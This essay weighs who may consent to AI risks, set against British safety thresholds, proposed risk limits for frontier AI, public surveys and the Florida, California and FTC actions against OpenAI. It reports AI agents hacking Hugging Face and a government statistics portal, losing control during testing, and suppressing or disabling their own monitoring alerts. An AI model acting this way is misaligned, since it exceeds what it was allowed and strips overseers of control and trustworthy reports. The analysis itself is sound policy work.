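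Nobody can obtain universal consent, since that would give each of about 8 billion people a veto. Under the argument, a public decision is enough, but it is unclear which public should decide. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Australians cannot vote for the American politicians who regulate OpenAI, so they would have no say even under a perfect US law.

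A better reply is that strict limits also impose losses on people who did not choose them. If caution delays a cure by two years, the patients who die in the meantime never agreed to the delay, so consent does not always favour caution. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them, and the law mostly reflects that view. They would give the patients' complaint less weight than a hacking victim's, while someone who cares only about outcomes would weigh the two equally. Either way, both groups have a claim to be heard, and a company that profits from one of the options is badly placed to judge between them.

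Altman could also argue that the public has already decided. Companies in a free society may generally do what the law does not forbid, Congress has not forbidden frontier models, and an elected president has refused to slow them down. This argument is serious but incomplete, because legislatures have also passed general laws against deception and unfair business practices, and courts have long held people liable for negligence. None of these laws makes a general exception for AI.

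Altman's statement that the world "should" accept some bad things is a recommendation, which anyone may make. The consent argument applies more to what OpenAI does before people have accepted or rejected that recommendation.

### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Science, 1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much risk people accept. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefits, which he estimated from what people spent on it or what it added to their income. He called a risk voluntary if people judge it for themselves, as skiers do, and involuntary if a government or other controlling body largely chooses it for them, as with electric power. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit.

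By this standard, a subscriber who relies on ChatGPT's advice takes a mostly voluntary risk, while a pensioner who answers a call from a cloned voice does not. Much of the harm Altman wants the world to accept comes from involuntary risks, which people tolerate far less.

Starr also found that the risk people accept seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous. This helps Altman's case, because if AI's benefits are as large as he expects, people might tolerate a lot of involuntary risk to get them.

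But Starr assumed that people find a risk acceptable if they put up with it, although they may put up with dirty air only because they cannot stop it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people directly, and the respondents thought many existing risks were too high.

### Britain's limits and the 10% figure

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested limits on the yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as normally intolerable for a worker. For a member of the public who has to bear a risk in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. It considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

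Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Tolerating a risk in this sense means living with it for the benefits while somebody keeps it under control. This standard is more demanding than Altman's "lighter touch", which may mean leaving out precautions that a company could afford. HSE's limits concern deaths, so they don't establish how many people may lose their savings to fraud.

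Altman plainly rejects a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, but comparing that figure with HSE's limits shows how far below 10% an ordinary safety standard would be. If the risk is 10% over four years and the same each year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or about 2.6%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is also each person's yearly risk of dying in it.

| Level of risk | Chance of death per year | Chance over four years |
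|---|---|---|
| HSE: broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |
| HSE: limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% |
| HSE: limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% |
| The 10% risk Altman rejects | About 1 in 38 | 10% |

The risk Altman rejects is about 260 times HSE's limit for the public. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten, the risk would still be 26 times the limit. A 1% risk of extinction over four years, which Altman has neither accepted nor rejected, would be about 25 times the limit.

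The comparison is rough because engineers can use records of failed valves and past explosions to estimate the risk from a chemical plant, but nobody has comparable records for human extinction. The percentages AI researchers give are personal judgements, and a limit of 0.04% is of little use if honest experts disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

HSE also suggested a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 defines catastrophe using almost the same number of victims but gives no probability. A legislature could combine the two by requiring developers to show that such an event is sufficiently unlikely.

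### Proposed limits for AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered limits of this kind in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a company might promise not to raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The three researchers think such a limit is more principled than one based on what a model can do, because it directly sets how much risk is too much. But they think risk is harder to measure reliably than capability. They therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability limits, and relying mainly on the capability limits to make decisions.

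In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI would escape human control. He called this the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test, Compton reportedly wanted the odds of igniting the atmosphere to be no worse than a few in a million. Tegmark's proposal would at least make companies show their reasoning, but a precise number could give false confidence, since a small error in one assumption might change it a thousandfold.

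Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define when a systemic risk is acceptable and to justify their criteria. The code does not set a probability threshold that applies to all of them. Each company therefore still proposes how much risk other people should bear, though it has to explain its choice to a regulator.

### What the public accepts

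Surveys from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, already found that Americans were cautious:

- Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The results were 80% for keeping the rules and 9% for speed.
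- The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.
- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never build it.

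The Gallup result is the most useful because respondents had to choose between safety and speed. But neither option mentioned higher prices, less access or a delayed cure, and people might have been less keen on safety rules if one had. The Future of Life Institute has an obvious interest in its result, although it is consistent with the other two.

None of these questions presented Altman's bargain, in which people accept more scams and hacks in return for wide access to AI. A fair question would describe both sides and ask respondents how much harm they would accept. The answers would be evidence of what the public wants, but they would not amount to consent. A majority willing to accept more fraud cannot agree to it on behalf of the people who will lose their money, unless a legislature turns that preference into law. The legislature can also compensate those people.

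### Florida's request to a court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has been trying to take the decision away from OpenAI. On 1 June 2026 he sued Altman and several OpenAI companies in the circuit court for Highlands County. The original complaint mainly concerned ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint accused the company of negligence, failing to warn Floridians of ChatGPT's dangers, misrepresenting its safety, and creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water.

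By mid-September, a judge had sent the case from federal court back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, six days before Politico published the interview with Altman, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI, while the case continues, from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Florida also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

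This request goes much further than the original complaint. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion as calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". Florida cites the Hugging Face break-in, attempts to hack US government websites, and an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. That weakens the claim that OpenAI is already a nuisance on this scale, but not the claim that its testing is dangerous.

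The motion also cites the industry's own warnings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, had said there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed the kind of order the state is seeking and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

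That is clever but not quite fair, because Altman backed a slowdown across the industry, and someone can want a rule for every company without wanting a court order that binds only theirs. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". He also said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A critic who cares about consent would object to that second statement, because OpenAI had just paused training and kept for itself the decision about when to resume. Florida's order would give outsiders a say in that decision.

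The order would also, oddly, let a judge in one Florida county decide whether a Californian company could build a product used around the world. Unlike Altman, the judge exercises public authority, but has no particular expertise in AI and answers to a tiny part of the affected public. If the court refuses the order, that will not necessarily mean OpenAI's testing is safe, because the court may only have found that a temporary injunction is the wrong remedy.

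On 5 October, Sunil still described the injunction as something Florida had requested, not an order in force. The case is at an early stage, and its claims remain allegations.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, on 16 November 2026. His complaint focuses on the July break-in. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

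Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, it undermines even the consent of people who chose to use OpenAI's products, since they could not weigh risks the company had kept from them. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

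*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the company's answer. Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. The problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. That is a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct, though the company may fairly ask why the lawsuit appears to single it out.

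The state relies on two broad laws, neither of them specific to AI. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law lets the attorney general ask a court to end a danger to the community. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

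The penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million Californians, the total would be $5 billion. The orders could matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

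The suit is less than three weeks old, so no court has yet tested the evidence. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, it sent them civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October. In demands of more than 50 pages each, the agency asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the investigation to the summer.

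The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This test combines the two sides of the dispute over Altman's remark, because it depends both on whether people had a choice, as in the consent argument, and on whether the good outweighs the bad, as in Altman's. But a public agency and the courts apply it, not the company that sells the product. Its main limitation is that it may not cover harm to anyone other than consumers, such as a foreign government whose website an agent has hacked.

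Curi reports that the agency also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products and to send demands to other AI organisations later. The FTC has not said that either company broke the law.

### Making developers pay

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, partly answers the consent argument. It doesn't require a company to ask everyone's permission, but it stops the company from keeping the benefits while strangers pay for the harm.

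Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and would cut the chance of a $100 million loss to outsiders from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer that never has to pay for the loss would save $2 million by leaving the safeguard out. If it had to pay in full, leaving the safeguard out would add $4 million to its expected damages, so it would do better to buy the safeguard.

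This works only if victims can prove their case. If they succeed one time in four, the safeguard saves the developer $1 million in expected damages, which is less than it costs. Fraud victims will often do worse, because they rarely know who cheated them, let alone which model wrote the message. Harm done by agents is easier to prove, since the developer usually has logs of what they did.

OpenAI is also disputing how far liability for misuse should extend, and has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because American law can hold the seller of a defective product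 liable even if the seller was not careless. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI.

There are good reasons not to make a developer pay for every crime in which someone used its model. A library is not responsible for what a murderer learned there, and a developer that had to pay for all misuse might refuse many harmless requests. But if the world accepts some misuse, as Altman recommends, and the developer owes nothing for it, the victims bear the losses that come with everyone else's access. Altman's position would be fairer if he paired it with a fund or insurance scheme for people harmed by AI. The reports of his interview mention no such proposal.

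Compensation is also different from consent. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, distinguishes rules that forbid taking something without the owner's agreement from rules that allow someone to take it and pay afterwards. Damages are the second kind of rule, which is reasonable for a stolen $1,500 but much less so for a death. Florida's injunction is closer to the first kind, because OpenAI would need approval before it went ahead.

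Liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. To address this, law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more, courts should be able to add punitive damages that reflect the disaster that nearly happened. The July break-in might qualify. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the direct damage at Hugging Face came to $1 million, a court could probably add no more than about $9 million, a small sum for OpenAI.
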